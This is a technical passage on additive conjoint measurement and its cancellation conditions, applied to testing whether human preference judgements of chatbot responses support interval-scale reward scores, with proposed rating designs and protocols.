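*Introduction*, the first chapter of the 1971 textbook *Foundations of Measurement*, describes the usual way to measure length, which depends on joining objects together. We make many exact copies of a short rod and lay them end to end. The growing row is a standard sequence, a series with equal steps, like the millimetre marks on a ruler. If another rod is longer than 480 copies and shorter than 481, its length is between 480 and 481 units. Using copies of a shorter rod would narrow the range.

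Preferences can't be added by laying them end to end, as lengths can. The physicist Norman Campbell wrote in 1920, in a passage quoted in *Fundamental Measurement*, that perfectly measurable properties differ from others in that we can find a physical process of addition for them. Campbell later sat on the British Association committee that argued about the loudness scale. Its final report, in 1940, is best known for his position that psychological attributes are not measurable because nobody can add them. He had conceded that some other way of assigning numbers might exist, but according to the *Foundations* chapter he thought it hardly worth discussing until somebody suggested one. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, agree with the critics that measurement models from classical physics mostly don't suit psychology, but not that this prevents psychologists from measuring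 anything.

Additive conjoint measurement compares the joint effects of pairs whose two components are of different kinds, instead of joining two objects of the same kind. Debreu published a version in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, working independently of Debreu, published theirs in 1964. Luce (1965) pointed out that the axioms don't assume any operation of joining, because a trade-off between the two components takes its place.

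### How trade-offs produce equal steps

Suppose a rater judges answers to one question that differ only in how many factual errors they contain and how clearly they are written. Rewriting a muddled answer to make it clear improves it by some amount, and this improvement can serve as the measuring rod. We look for the number of errors at which a muddled answer is exactly as good as a clear answer with 10 errors. If that number is 6, we look for a muddled answer exactly as good as a clear answer with 6 errors, and carry on in the same way:

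- A muddled answer with 6 errors is as good as a clear one with 10.
- A muddled answer with 3 errors is as good as a clear one with 6.
- A muddled answer with 1 error is as good as a clear one with 3.

Each reduction in errors makes up for the same loss of clarity, so if accuracy and clarity contribute separately to an answer's value, the reductions from 10 errors to 6, from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 1 are worth the same. We can therefore score 10, 6, 3 and 1 errors as 0, 1, 2 and 3. These scores are more than a ranking, because they show that going from 3 errors to 1 is worth as much as going from 10 to 6, even though the rater only had to say when two answers were equally good. To place an answer with 8 errors more exactly, we would repeat the procedure with a smaller difference in clarity.

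The steps in accuracy would mean little if measuring them against a different change in clarity gave different steps. Suppose 10, 6 and 3 errors have accuracy scores of 0, 1 and 2, and muddled and clear writing have clarity scores of 0 and 1. If the rater finds a very clear answer with 10 errors as good as a clear one with 6, both must total 2, so very clear writing has a clarity score of 2. A very clear answer with 6 errors and a clear one with 3 then both total 3, so the rater should find them equally good. If the rater doesn't, accuracy and clarity don't add.

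Debreu treated the problem as geometry. On a chart with accuracy on one axis and clarity on the other, a curve runs through each set of equally good answers. These curves and the vertical and horizontal lines form three families. Value is additive if we can stretch the two axes until all three families consist of parallel straight lines. The mathematicians Thomsen and Blaschke had already shown that this is possible when small hexagons drawn along the three families always close. In the example, six answers surround the clear answer with 6 errors, and the rater's last judgement determines whether the hexagon closes.

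### The four conditions

Here (a, x) is a response with accuracy a and clarity x, ≽ means "is at least as good as", and ~ means "is exactly as good as". The order must be complete and transitive, as with preferences between gambles, and the theory adds four conditions.

Single cancellation, whose older name is independence, requires that two levels of one factor have the same order at every level of the other. If (a, x) ≽ (b, x) for one clarity level x, then (a, w) ≽ (b, w) for every clarity level w. Likewise, the order of two clarity levels must be the same at every accuracy level. This condition could easily fail for chatbot responses. Clear writing improves a correct explanation of a drug's dosage, but it may make a wrong explanation worse, because the reader is more likely to follow it.

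Single cancellation only ranks the levels of each factor. A table with three levels of accuracy and three of clarity contains nine responses and 36 pairs of responses. In 27 of the pairs, one response is at least as good as the other on both factors, so single cancellation determines which is better. In the other nine, one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, and single cancellation doesn't constrain which is better overall.

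Double cancellation does constrain these trade-offs. It requires that

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

To see why, suppose the value of a response is f(a) + g(x), where f scores accuracy and g scores clarity. The two premises become

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y).

Adding the two inequalities puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion. The argument holds for any additive scores, so an order that violates double cancellation has no additive scores. The rater's last judgement about very clear answers was a case of double cancellation in which every comparison was a tie.

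Solvability requires that a change in one factor can always be matched exactly by a change in the other. Given any a, b and x, there must be a clarity level y for which (a, x) ~ (b, y), and the same must hold with the factors exchanged. This condition made it possible to find a muddled answer exactly as good as each clear one. The full condition is demanding, because there may be no improvement in style large enough to make up for lethal medical advice. A weaker version requires an exact match only when one available level is too good and another is not good enough.

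The Archimedean condition requires that equal steps eventually add up to any difference, however large. More exactly, a standard sequence that stays between two fixed levels must have a finite number of steps. A rater would violate this condition by finding each extra spelling mistake equally bad but preferring an answer with any number of them to one that recommends a lethal dose. The sequence of one mistake, two mistakes and so on would never reach the lethal answer, so no real numbers could represent this rater's preferences. The condition is named after Archimedes, who assumed that enough copies of the shorter of two lengths will exceed the longer one.

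### What the theorem guarantees

If an order meets all four conditions and both factors make a difference, there are scores f and g for which

(a, x) ≽ (b, y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y).

Any other pair of additive scores f′ and g′ for the same order must have the form

f′ = αf + β and g′ = αg + γ, with α > 0.

Each factor therefore has an interval scale. The constants β and γ can differ, but the multiplier α is the same for both factors, so their scales share a unit, as the scores for different prompts do in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. Here, however, the unit is shared between factors, and a scale built from responses to one prompt doesn't show whether a one-point difference on that prompt equals a one-point difference on another.

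Debreu's topological proof assumes that each factor varies continuously. Luce and Tukey's algebraic proof also covers factors whose levels are equally spaced, like whole numbers. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues that the algebraic approach is preferable, although researchers use the topological one more often.

### A table that no rescaling makes additive

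Suppose a rater ranks nine responses from 1, the worst, to 9, the best.

| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium accuracy | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| High accuracy | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so single cancellation holds, but double cancellation fails. The response ranked 3 beats the one ranked 2, so the step from low to medium clarity is worth more than the step from low to medium accuracy. The response ranked 8 beats the one ranked 7, so the step from medium to high clarity is worth more than the step from medium to high accuracy. If the factors add, moving from low to high clarity must then be worth more than moving from low to high accuracy. But the response with low accuracy and high clarity ranks 4, below the one with high accuracy and low clarity, which ranks 6. Any order-preserving rescaling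 of the ranks would keep these three comparisons, so none can make the table additive.

The next table looks less additive. Each number is the product of an accuracy value (1, 2 or 4) and a clarity value (1, 3 or 7).

| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Medium accuracy | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| High accuracy | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Going from low to medium accuracy adds 1 point at low clarity and 7 points at high clarity. This is a statistical interaction between the factors, but taking logarithms removes it, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In base 2, each step in accuracy then adds 1 at every level of clarity. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* contrasts analysis of variance, which tests whether the numbers as they stand are sums of row and column effects, with conjoint measurement, which tests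 whether some increasing transformation could turn them into such sums.

Replacing the products with their ranks gives the first table with the 4 and the 6 swapped. Whether additive scores exist depends on one judgement, between an accurate but unclear response and a clear but inaccurate one.

A 3 × 3 table is a weak test of double cancellation. There are 42 ways to arrange the ranks 1 to 9 so that they increase along every row and column, and only six of them violate the condition. A table chosen at random from the 42 would therefore have an 86% chance of passing.

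Passing also leaves the scores only partly determined. The ranks of the product table fit accuracy scores of 0, 1 and 2 with clarity scores of 0, 1.58 and 2.81, which are the logarithms of the table's factors. They also fit accuracy scores of 0, 1 and 1.1 with clarity scores of 0, 1.05 and 2.1, or accuracy scores of 0, 1 and 10 with clarity scores of 0, 9.5 and 19.1. The second step in accuracy could therefore be a tenth of the first or nine times as large. The ranks restrict clarity more, since neither step in clarity can be twice as large as the other.

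*Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons determines the scales as tightly as the theorem does. Strict preferences alone are never enough, because every strict inequality stays true under a small enough change to the scores. The set must also include some responses that are exactly equal in value, as in the standard sequence.

### Why finite data need further conditions

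Double cancellation is sufficient in the theorem because solvability guarantees unlimited responses for building standard sequences. A dataset has only finitely many responses, and an order on a few responses can pass every test of double cancellation without being additive, as in the following ranks.

| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 | Clarity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
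| Accuracy 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Accuracy 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Accuracy 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 16 |

We can pick three rows and three columns from this table in 16 ways, and all 16 smaller tables satisfy double cancellation. Four comparisons nevertheless contradict one another if the factors add:

- 3 beats 2, so going from clarity 1 to 2 is worth more than going from accuracy 1 to 2.
- 10 beats 9, so going from accuracy 3 to 4 is worth more than going from clarity 1 to 2.
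- 15 beats 14, so going from clarity 3 to 4 is worth more than going from accuracy 3 to 4.
- 8 beats 7, so going from accuracy 1 to 2 is worth more than going from clarity 3 to 4.

Each step is worth more than the one before, and the last step is the same as the first, so the step from accuracy 1 to 2 would have to be worth more than itself. Triple cancellation, which has three premises instead of two, rules out this contradiction. It requires a step in accuracy to have the same size whichever step in clarity we measure it against.

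The logician Dana Scott gave the general rule in 1964. It applies to any list of comparisons between a first and a second response in which the first responses, taken together, have the same accuracy levels and the same clarity levels as the second responses, each the same number of times. Under additive scores, the two groups have equal totals, so the first response cannot be at least as good as the second in every comparison and strictly better in one. Scott also proved that, for a finite set of responses, additive scores exist if no list breaks this rule. Double cancellation covers certain lists of three comparisons and triple cancellation certain lists of four, but larger tables can require longer lists.

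According to Narens (1974), researchers handle finite structures by solving sets of inequalities, as Scott did, and infinite ones by constructing sequences. Solving inequalities is usually the practical choice for data. A computer can treat the row and column scores as unknowns, write one inequality for each comparison and look for a solution. If it finds one, the table satisfies all of Scott's conditions, so there is no need to check each one.

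Finite data can't test solvability directly, because it is a claim about which answers are possible. If none of the available muddled answers is exactly as good as the clear answer with 10 errors, one that nobody has written yet might be. Finite data can't directly test the Archimedean condition either. If no answer in a dataset has more than 20 spelling mistakes, the data are consistent both with 1,000 mistakes being as bad as one lethal error and with no number of mistakes being that bad.

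Scott's conditions test these assumptions only indirectly. If an order meets all four conditions, every finite table drawn from it must be additive. A table that breaks one of Scott's conditions therefore shows that at least one of the four is false, but not which one. The 4 by 4 table, for instance, could belong to a larger set of responses that violates double cancellation elsewhere. A table that meets Scott's conditions does not prove that exact matches exist outside it.

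### Three or more factors

When there are at least three factors, independence can replace double cancellation. Debreu proved that additive scores exist if at least three factors matter, the factors vary continuously, the preferences are continuous and every group of factors is independent of the rest. For example, if responses also differ in tone, independence requires that a rater who prefers one combination of accuracy and clarity to another when both responses are friendly also prefers it when both are curt.

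Joint independence is stronger than single cancellation for each factor separately. Suppose a response's value is accuracy × tone + clarity, with every level positive. Raising any one factor always raises the value, so single cancellation holds for each. Now take one response with accuracy 2 and clarity 1, and another with accuracy 1 and clarity 3. If both have tone 1, their values are 3 and 4, and the second is better. If both have tone 3, their values are 7 and 6, and the first is better. Joint independence fails because tone changes how much accuracy matters relative to clarity.

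When every pair of factors is independent of the third, double cancellation follows. Start with its two premises, with every response at tone t:

(a, y, t) ≽ (b, x, t) and (b, z, t) ≽ (c, y, t).

Choose a tone u that exactly makes up for lowering clarity from y to x. By independence, it does so at every level of accuracy, so (a, x, u) ~ (a, y, t) and (c, x, u) ~ (c, y, t). The first premise then gives

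(a, x, u) ≽ (b, x, t).

Both responses have clarity x, so we can change it to z in both:

(a, z, u) ≽ (b, z, t).

By the second premise, (b, z, t) is at least as good as (c, y, t), which is exactly as good as (c, x, u). Therefore

(a, z, u) ≽ (c, x, u).

Both responses now have tone u, and changing it to t in both gives the conclusion of double cancellation. The proof works because the third factor represents the difference between x and y while the other two factors change. It still relies on solvability to guarantee that a suitable tone u exists.

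Adding a factor, such as tone, makes violations of additivity easier to detect, because a failure of independence takes two comparisons to detect and a failure of double cancellation takes three. The researcher only has to find one trade-off between the other factors that people resolve differently when both responses are curt than when both are friendly.

### The additive form is a choice

If f(a) + g(x) ranks the responses correctly, so does e^f(a) × e^g(x), because the exponential function is increasing and turns sums into products. The order therefore supports both forms equally well. Equal steps in the additive form become equal ratios in the multiplicative form. The allowed changes to the scores also differ, since in the multiplicative form we can multiply each factor's scores by its own positive constant and raise both factors' scores to the same positive power without changing the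 order.

Luce and Suppes suggest that Archimedes' axioms for unequal balances were perhaps the first partial treatment of conjoint measurement. The tilt of such a balance depends on each object's weight and its distance from the pivot. The product of weight and distance orders the tilts correctly, and so does the sum of their logarithms. Physicists routinely use the product because it fits with the rest of mechanics, but no experiment on the order of tilts would reveal that fit.

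The choice matters for reward scores because it can change which policy has the higher average. In the product table, suppose one policy always gives the response worth 12, and another gives the responses worth 28 and 1 equally often. The second policy has the higher average, 14.5 against 12. If we take base-2 logarithms, the first has the higher average, 3.58 against 2.40. Both sets of numbers represent the nine responses perfectly, and every cancellation condition holds for both.

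An order that satisfies the conditions gives an interval scale for each factor once we choose to represent their combination by addition. Deciding whether a developer should maximise the average of the sums requires other evidence, such as preferences between gambles.

### How conjoint analysis differs

Additive conjoint measurement tests whether factors have additive effects. Conjoint analysis, a market research method with a similar name, usually assumes additivity and estimates how much each feature of a product matters to buyers. Researchers might show people phones that differ in price, screen size and battery life, and ask them to rate the phones or choose between them. A regression then estimates a value for each level of each feature, and the researchers add these values to predict which phone people will choose. They can also include interactions between features.

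A regression estimates row and column effects whether or not the table has an additive representation. If we treat the ranks in the first 3 by 3 table as ratings and fit the best sum of row and column effects, the fit accounts for 94% of the variation, even though no rescaling could make that table additive. The same regression accounts for only 85% of the variation in the product table, even though taking logarithms makes that table exactly additive.

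## How to lay out preference data for a conjoint test

A conjoint test needs a table that combines every row level with every column level, and judgements that rank the cells. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain such a table, because most pairs appear only once and the two responses differ in many ways at once. Researchers would have to collect new judgements, using responses, features or prompts as the rows and columns. Each choice tests a different assumption behind reward scores. The three designs described here are proposals, not published studies, although psychologists have run similar experiments on loudness.

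### Response by response

A conjoint test can use six responses to one prompt, divided into two sets of three. The first set forms the rows of a table and the second forms the columns. Raters compare each row response with each column response many times, choosing the better one each time. Each cell holds the percentage of comparisons that the row response won.

| | Against x | Against y | Against z |
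|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| b | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| c | 65% | 70% | 85% |

If choices depend on score differences, the percentage in each cell rises with the row's score minus the column's score. Subtracting a score is the same as adding its negative, so the rows and columns form an additive structure, and double cancellation must hold:

if P(a,y) ≥ P(b,x) and P(b,z) ≥ P(c,y), then P(a,z) ≥ P(c,x).

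The proof adds the two premises and cancels r(b) and r(y), as it did with accuracy and clarity. The link function must be strictly increasing but need not be logistic.

Both premises hold in the table, since 45 is more than 40 and 80 is more than 70. But a beats z only 55% of the time, while c beats x 65% of the time, so no set of scores can produce these percentages under any link function.

If those two figures are swapped, so that a beats z 65% of the time and c beats x 55% of the time, score differences can put all nine percentages in the right order. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, and of 1.8, 0.2 and −1 for x, y and z, do this. The Bradley-Terry model still doesn't fit, because it requires b's log-odds of winning to exceed a's by the same amount against every opponent, but the gap is 0.44 against x, 0.61 against y and 0.77 against z. With these data, a researcher could reject the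 logistic formula and keep the idea that choices depend on score differences.

Single cancellation is easier to check, since it only requires the row responses to have the same order against every opponent. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) shows that this is equivalent to the strict form of strong stochastic transitivity, so passing it supports little more than a ranking. The original table passes because the percentages rise down every column and along every row.

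Double cancellation can also fail because some pairs are harder to compare than others. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) discusses models that, like Thurstone's general formula, divide the difference in utility by a number, here λ, for how hard each pair is to compare. Suppose the six scores above are the responses' true values, and λ is 1 for most pairs. If a and z are very different and their λ is 5, their difference of 1 has the same effect as a difference of 0.2, and a wins 55% of the time instead of 65%. If c and x are nearly identical texts and their λ is 0.2, their difference of 0.2 has the same effect as a difference of 1, and c wins 65% of the time instead of 55%. These two changes produce the table that failed. The failure would then show that choice rates don't rank differences in value correctly, but the values could still form an interval scale.

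Davidson and Marschak's theory excludes choices made with certainty, and this design should too. For example, raters shouldn't compare a text with a copy that has an added spelling mistake.

### Feature by feature

In the second design, researchers write nine answers to one prompt, one for each combination of three factual error counts and three levels of clarity. Raters see two answers at a time and say which they would rather receive. The analysis tests whether an answer's value is the sum of one contribution from its error count and another from its clarity.

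Suppose a rater's choices between gambles have already given these utilities for answers about a medicine.

| | Muddled | Clear | Very clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 errors | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No errors | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each utility is the product of an accuracy score (−1, 1 or 2) and a clarity score (1, 2 or 3). When an answer has two errors or none, the rater prefers clearer writing. When it has six, the rater prefers muddled writing, perhaps because a reader is less likely to act on it. Single cancellation therefore fails, and no additive scores for accuracy and clarity can reproduce the rater's preferences. The nine utilities are still an interval scale, and a developer could reasonably train a policy to maximise their average. Reward training requires a number for each whole response, but that number doesn't have to be a sum over features.

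The psychologists David Krantz and Amos Tversky developed polynomial conjoint measurement for features that interact. With three factors, further cancellation conditions distinguish the forms a + b + c, a × b × c, (a + b) × c and a × b + c. If the nine answers pass the additive test, researchers get scales for accuracy and clarity in the same unit, and they can compare the totals with a reward model's scores.

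#### Choosing the features

Researchers could look for features that already affect raters' choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. This type of network breaks down text representations into a small number of readable features. In data from Chatbot Arena, with length held constant, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. The method also shows which features vary in a dataset. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the dataset can't reveal a preference about formality.

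Movva and colleagues then predicted choices by adding up the features' effects on the log-odds. Across their datasets, this improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did. The reward model may have used details that were not on the list, so the gap isn't evidence against additivity. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their lists are a poor guide to the effect of factual errors.

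Average effects can hide interactions. In the table above, average utility rises from 0.67 to 1.33 to 2 as the writing gets clearer, even though clearer writing makes the worst answer worse. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) reanalyzes a survey in which Americans chose between hypothetical immigrants. The original analysis found little difference, on average, between immigrants from Mexico and from European countries. Ham and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered in any way, given the other features, and found that it did.

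#### Collecting the comparisons that matter

Single cancellation determines the results of 27 of the 36 comparisons in a 3 by 3 table. Assuming those results instead of collecting them saves the raters' time, but it can invalidate the test. Gigerenzer and Strube (1983) give an example in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?* In 1972, Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt had asked whether the loudness of a tone played to both ears is the sum of a contribution from each ear. Their design called for 2,592 comparisons. They ran 450, filled in the rest by assuming that more intense tones sound louder, and ranked the tones by how many others they beat. Gigerenzer and Strube calculated that the assumed results alone satisfied double cancellation in every case that could test it.

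The same thing happens in a table of nine answers. Suppose researchers fill in the 27 obvious comparisons and raters toss a coin in the other nine. The average number of wins for each answer would then be:

| | Muddled | Clear | Very clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 errors | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| No errors | 4 | 6 | 8 |

These numbers are perfectly additive, even though they contain no information from the raters. Researchers should instead ask raters directly about the three comparisons in each double cancellation test, and check single cancellation rather than assume it.

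Matching is another way to run the test. Gigerenzer and Strube had listeners adjust one tone until two pairs of tones sounded equally loud. Raters could match a given answer by choosing from a series of answers with different numbers of errors. Suppose a rater judges a muddled answer with 5 errors to be as good as a clear one with 8, and a clear answer with 3 errors to be as good as a very clear one with 5. If accuracy and clarity add, a muddled answer with 3 errors must be as good as a very clear one with 8. A rater who instead matches the very clear answer to a muddled one with 1 error has violated additivity, unless the choice was a slip.

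### Prompt by prompt

The third design tests whether value adds up across prompts, the assumption that matters most for comparing policies. Raters see two prompts and two bundles, each containing one response to each prompt, and choose the bundle they would rather have an assistant produce. The instructions should specify that users send the two prompts equally often, since otherwise a rater may give extra weight to whichever prompt seems more common.

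In the earlier example, two prompts each have responses worth 0, 1 and 3, but raters make larger errors on the second prompt, which compresses its scores to 0, 0.33 and 1. A, B and C are the responses to the first prompt, and D, E and F are the responses to the second. The table shows each bundle's true value, with its total reward score in brackets.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (0) | 1 (0.33) | 3 (1) |
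| B | 1 (1) | 2 (1.33) | 4 (2) |
| C | 3 (3) | 4 (3.33) | 6 (4) |

A rater who judges these bundles accurately is indifferent between B with D and A with E. This tie shows that going from A to B on the first prompt is worth as much as going from D to E on the second, although the reward model's score difference is three times as large for the first change. The rater also prefers A with F to B with E, but the reward totals reverse that order. Multiplying the second prompt's scores by 3 corrects both mistakes, so the design provides the common unit that the two prompts' scores lacked.

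Failing the test would be direct evidence against averaging reward across prompts. Suppose one dangerous medical answer makes a rater distrust the assistant so much that a better answer to the other prompt adds nothing. The value of the second answer then depends on the first, so no separate scores for the two prompts can represent the rater's preferences.

Whether this matters for training depends on who receives the answers, since one person who gets both may judge them together, while two strangers who get one each can't. A developer concerned mainly with separate users should tell raters that the responses in each bundle go to different people. The design could also include a third prompt, to check whether raters make the same trade-off between the first two responses regardless of the third.

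In the closest published experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to choose between models that differed on three prompts. The experiment shows that people can make such judgements. However, they tested which training data predicted the choices, and didn't cross the responses in a table to test whether the values add.

Improvements on the second prompt are used here to measure preferences on the first, as money is in willingness to pay. Dyer and Sarin (1981) warn in *Relative Risk Aversion* that payments measure strength of preference only under difference independence. Under this condition, how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another doesn't depend on how much money they have, and the value of extra money doesn't depend on the outcome. The same condition must hold for bundles if their scores are to measure strength of preference as well as trade-offs.

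### Additive value and utility under risk

Suppose one of these designs gives A, B and C additive values of 0, 1 and 3 for a rater. An even chance of A or C then has an average value of 1.5, compared with 1 for B. But this rater is cautious about gambles and would rather have B for certain. The rater's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities could then be the square roots of the additive values, which give the gamble an average of 0.87, compared with 1 for B.

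Both sets of numbers are interval scales, and both describe the rater correctly. The additive values represent trade-offs between sure outcomes, and the utilities represent choices between gambles. The relation between them is curved, so changing the zero and the unit can't turn one into the other.

In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Sarin (1979) developed a theory of interval scales based on how strongly people prefer one certain outcome to another. In a later paper, they used such scales to separate dislike of risk from the value of the outcomes. In their example, a person finds three oranges for certain as good as an even chance of eight oranges or none. Economists would normally call this person risk averse, since the gamble averages four oranges. But if the person values going from none to three as much as going from three to eight, three oranges are halfway in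 value between none and eight. The person's choice then reflects the declining value of extra oranges and no dislike of risk.

#### A lottery check

Researchers could check whether any additive scale of responses matches a rater's utilities. They find a response halfway between A and C on the scale, which here has a value of 1.5, and offer the rater a choice between that response for certain and an even chance of A or C. If the rater is indifferent, the utilities agree with the additive scale at that point. The cautious rater prefers the certain response, and would be indifferent only if its value fell to 0.75, because the square root of 0.75 is 0.87. By repeating the question with other pairs of endpoints, researchers can find the curve that relates additive values to utilities and use it to convert one into the other.

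Because a policy answers many people, a question about a mix of responses can be worded as one person's risk ("You have an even chance of receiving A or C") or as a guaranteed split across users ("Half of a thousand users will receive A and the other half C"). A rater could be cautious about the risk but not the split, or could dislike the split because it treats users unequally. Developers should ask about the situation they want the average reward to represent.

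People disagree about whether the two scales should match. Dyer and Sarin cite John Harsanyi's view that choices between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this view because the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk. Evidence that people's answers differ matters for measurement, though it would not settle what they ought to prefer. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* aimed to show such differences in behaviour.

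In the prompt-by-prompt design, if there are enough responses to satisfy solvability, a mismatch also means that the developer's preferences between policies violate at least one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. If the preferences met all four, Whitfill and Slocum's theorem would give one set of scores that both adds across prompts and averages correctly over gambles, and any other additive scores would differ from these only in zero and unit. A cautious developer might violate the conditions by wanting to avoid bad answers to two prompts occurring together, a preference that separate probabilities for each prompt can't express.

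An additive scale can also differ from strength of preference when no gambles are involved. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) imagine a person who values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a number that depends on consumption. Taking logarithms makes this additive without changing the person's ranking of lives. For quality between 0.2 and 1, the midpoint is 0.60 in strength of preference but about 0.45 on the additive scale. Starting from a life of 50 years, the person would give up 40 years to improve quality either from 0.2 to 0.45 or from 0.45 to 1.

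Smith and Dyer warn that an analyst who asks for the halfway point will probably get the answer 0.60, because people ignore the years they would give up. Adding up scales built from such answers can rank lives wrongly. Researchers using the feature-by-feature design should therefore derive their scales from trade-offs rather than ask raters how many errors seem halfway between none and six.

Some economists doubt that strength-of-preference questions mean anything, because no choice corresponds to the answer. The lottery check avoids this objection because raters answer it by choosing.

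### A protocol

Researchers should first run a pilot study to choose the levels of accuracy and clarity. If raters always prefer the answer with fewer errors, however badly it is written, the nine answers have ranks 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 in successive rows. This order passes double cancellation even though raters never traded accuracy against clarity. Researchers should adjust the levels until raters sometimes prefer a much clearer answer to a slightly more accurate one.

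The levels should also cover the range that matters in use. Gigerenzer and Strube suspected that earlier loudness studies had found additivity because the intensities in the two ears were too similar. They proposed that the two ears' contributions add only up to a certain difference in intensity, beyond which the louder tone alone determines the loudness. When they tested a wider range, their 12 listeners violated additivity in 33 of 48 tests. A study of chatbot answers with only minor errors could similarly miss what happens when an error is dangerous.

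Each cell needs several versions of its answer so that the results don't depend on the wording of any one version. Versions should have similar lengths unless length is one of the factors. Separate readers can check that the "clear" answers are clearer and that rewriting hasn't changed the facts.

Raters should then judge the important pairs more than once. Ryan's 2015 paper on choice probabilities describes an experiment by Ulrich Schmidt and Tibor Neugebauer in which 24 people made the same 28 choices between gambles on three consecutive days. People who changed their answers from day to day committed most of the violations of independence. A single round would have made these inconsistencies look like settled preferences. Raters can remember text more easily than a tone, so researchers should spread repetitions over several days, mix in other pairs and sometimes use a different version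 of the same answer.

Each pair should appear equally often in both orders. Suppose being shown first adds 0.5 to a response's score. In the response-by-response design, if the row response always comes first, every score difference shifts by the same amount. Double cancellation still holds, but a 50% choice rate no longer means that the two responses are equally good. In the other designs, the same bonus could reverse a close comparison and create a false violation. Researchers should also randomise the sequence of pairs. They can use Ham and colleagues' method to test whether presentation order, earlier pairs or fatigue affected the choices.

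#### Analysing each rater first

Pooling can make additive raters look non-additive. A test of double cancellation uses three comparisons: (a, y) against (b, x), (b, z) against (c, y), and (c, x) against (a, z). If a rater's values are additive, the three differences in value must sum to zero, because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Three raters could have the following differences.

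| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, y) minus (b, x) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| (b, z) minus (c, y) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| (c, x) minus (a, z) | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Each rater's preferences are additive, but two out of three raters prefer the first response in every comparison, so the majority preferences violate double cancellation. Researchers should therefore test and scale each rater's judgements separately. They can then pool raters whose scales agree and report the others as groups with different preferences.

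#### Comparing reward scores with the human scale

The last step is to run the reward model on the same responses and plot its scores against the human scale. For a policy trained with DPO, researchers can instead use

β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference policy's probability of it).

The difference in this quantity between two responses to the same prompt serves as their reward difference, and Whitfill and Slocum compared such differences with stated payments. Reward training averages its scores, so if the lottery check has shown that utilities differ from additive values, the human scale in the plot should use utilities.

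If the reward scores measure the same quantity on an interval scale, the points lie on a rising straight line:

reward score = m × human value + k, with m > 0.

A rising curve means the model ranks the responses correctly but spaces them wrongly, which can happen even when the correlation is high. For example, human values of 0, 1 and 3 and reward scores of 0, 1 and 1.73 have a correlation of 0.96, but the second step is twice the first on the human scale and only 0.73 times the first on the reward scale. As the opening example about averages showed, this difference can change which policy looks better.

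The human scale is uncertain, especially when the table is small and many different spacings fit the same judgements. Researchers should show the range of values that fit each rater's judgements and check whether any straight line passes through all the ranges. They should also include some responses that a policy produced naturally. A reward model may score an answer with planted errors oddly because nothing like it appeared in training.

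Comparisons across prompts require every prompt's line to have the same slope m, though the constant k can vary. In the prompt-by-prompt example, each prompt's reward scores lie on a straight line, but the slope is 1 for the first prompt and one-third for the second. Plotting the prompts separately and rescaling each line would hide this difference, so the plot has to use the common unit derived from raters' choices between bundles.

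## Testing cancellation conditions on noisy choices

The cancellation conditions apply to raters' true choice probabilities, but researchers see only percentages from a limited number of judgements. Even when the probabilities fit an additive structure perfectly, some percentages will be in the wrong order by chance.

In the response-by-response table that score differences could explain, a beats z 65% of the time and c beats x 55% of the time. If raters judge each pair 20 times, c will seem to do better against x than a does against z in about one experiment in five. If the other two comparisons come out right, this reversal looks like a violation of double cancellation. With 200 judgements per pair, the reversal happens about 2% of the time. Researchers therefore need to know how many violations noise alone would produce.

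### Counting violations

The simplest approach is to check double cancellation on every 3 by 3 subtable, which consists of the nine cells where any three rows and any three columns cross. A 4 by 4 table contains 16 of these subtables and a 5 by 5 table contains 100.

In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), Perline, Wright and Wainer tested cancellation conditions on the records of 490 released prisoners. The United States Board of Parole predicted who would complete parole from nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether a prisoner had finished high school or had a history of using opiates. The researchers left out the eight people for whom all nine facts were favourable and grouped the rest by their number of favourable facts. This gave a table with eight rows, one for each group, and nine columns, one for each fact. Each cell gave the percentage of the group for whom that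 fact was favourable.

They then ran a program that searches for the increasing rescaling that brings a table closest to sums of row scores and column scores. It measures the remaining misfit as

stress = √[Σ(rescaled value − row score − column score)² / Σ(rescaled value)²].

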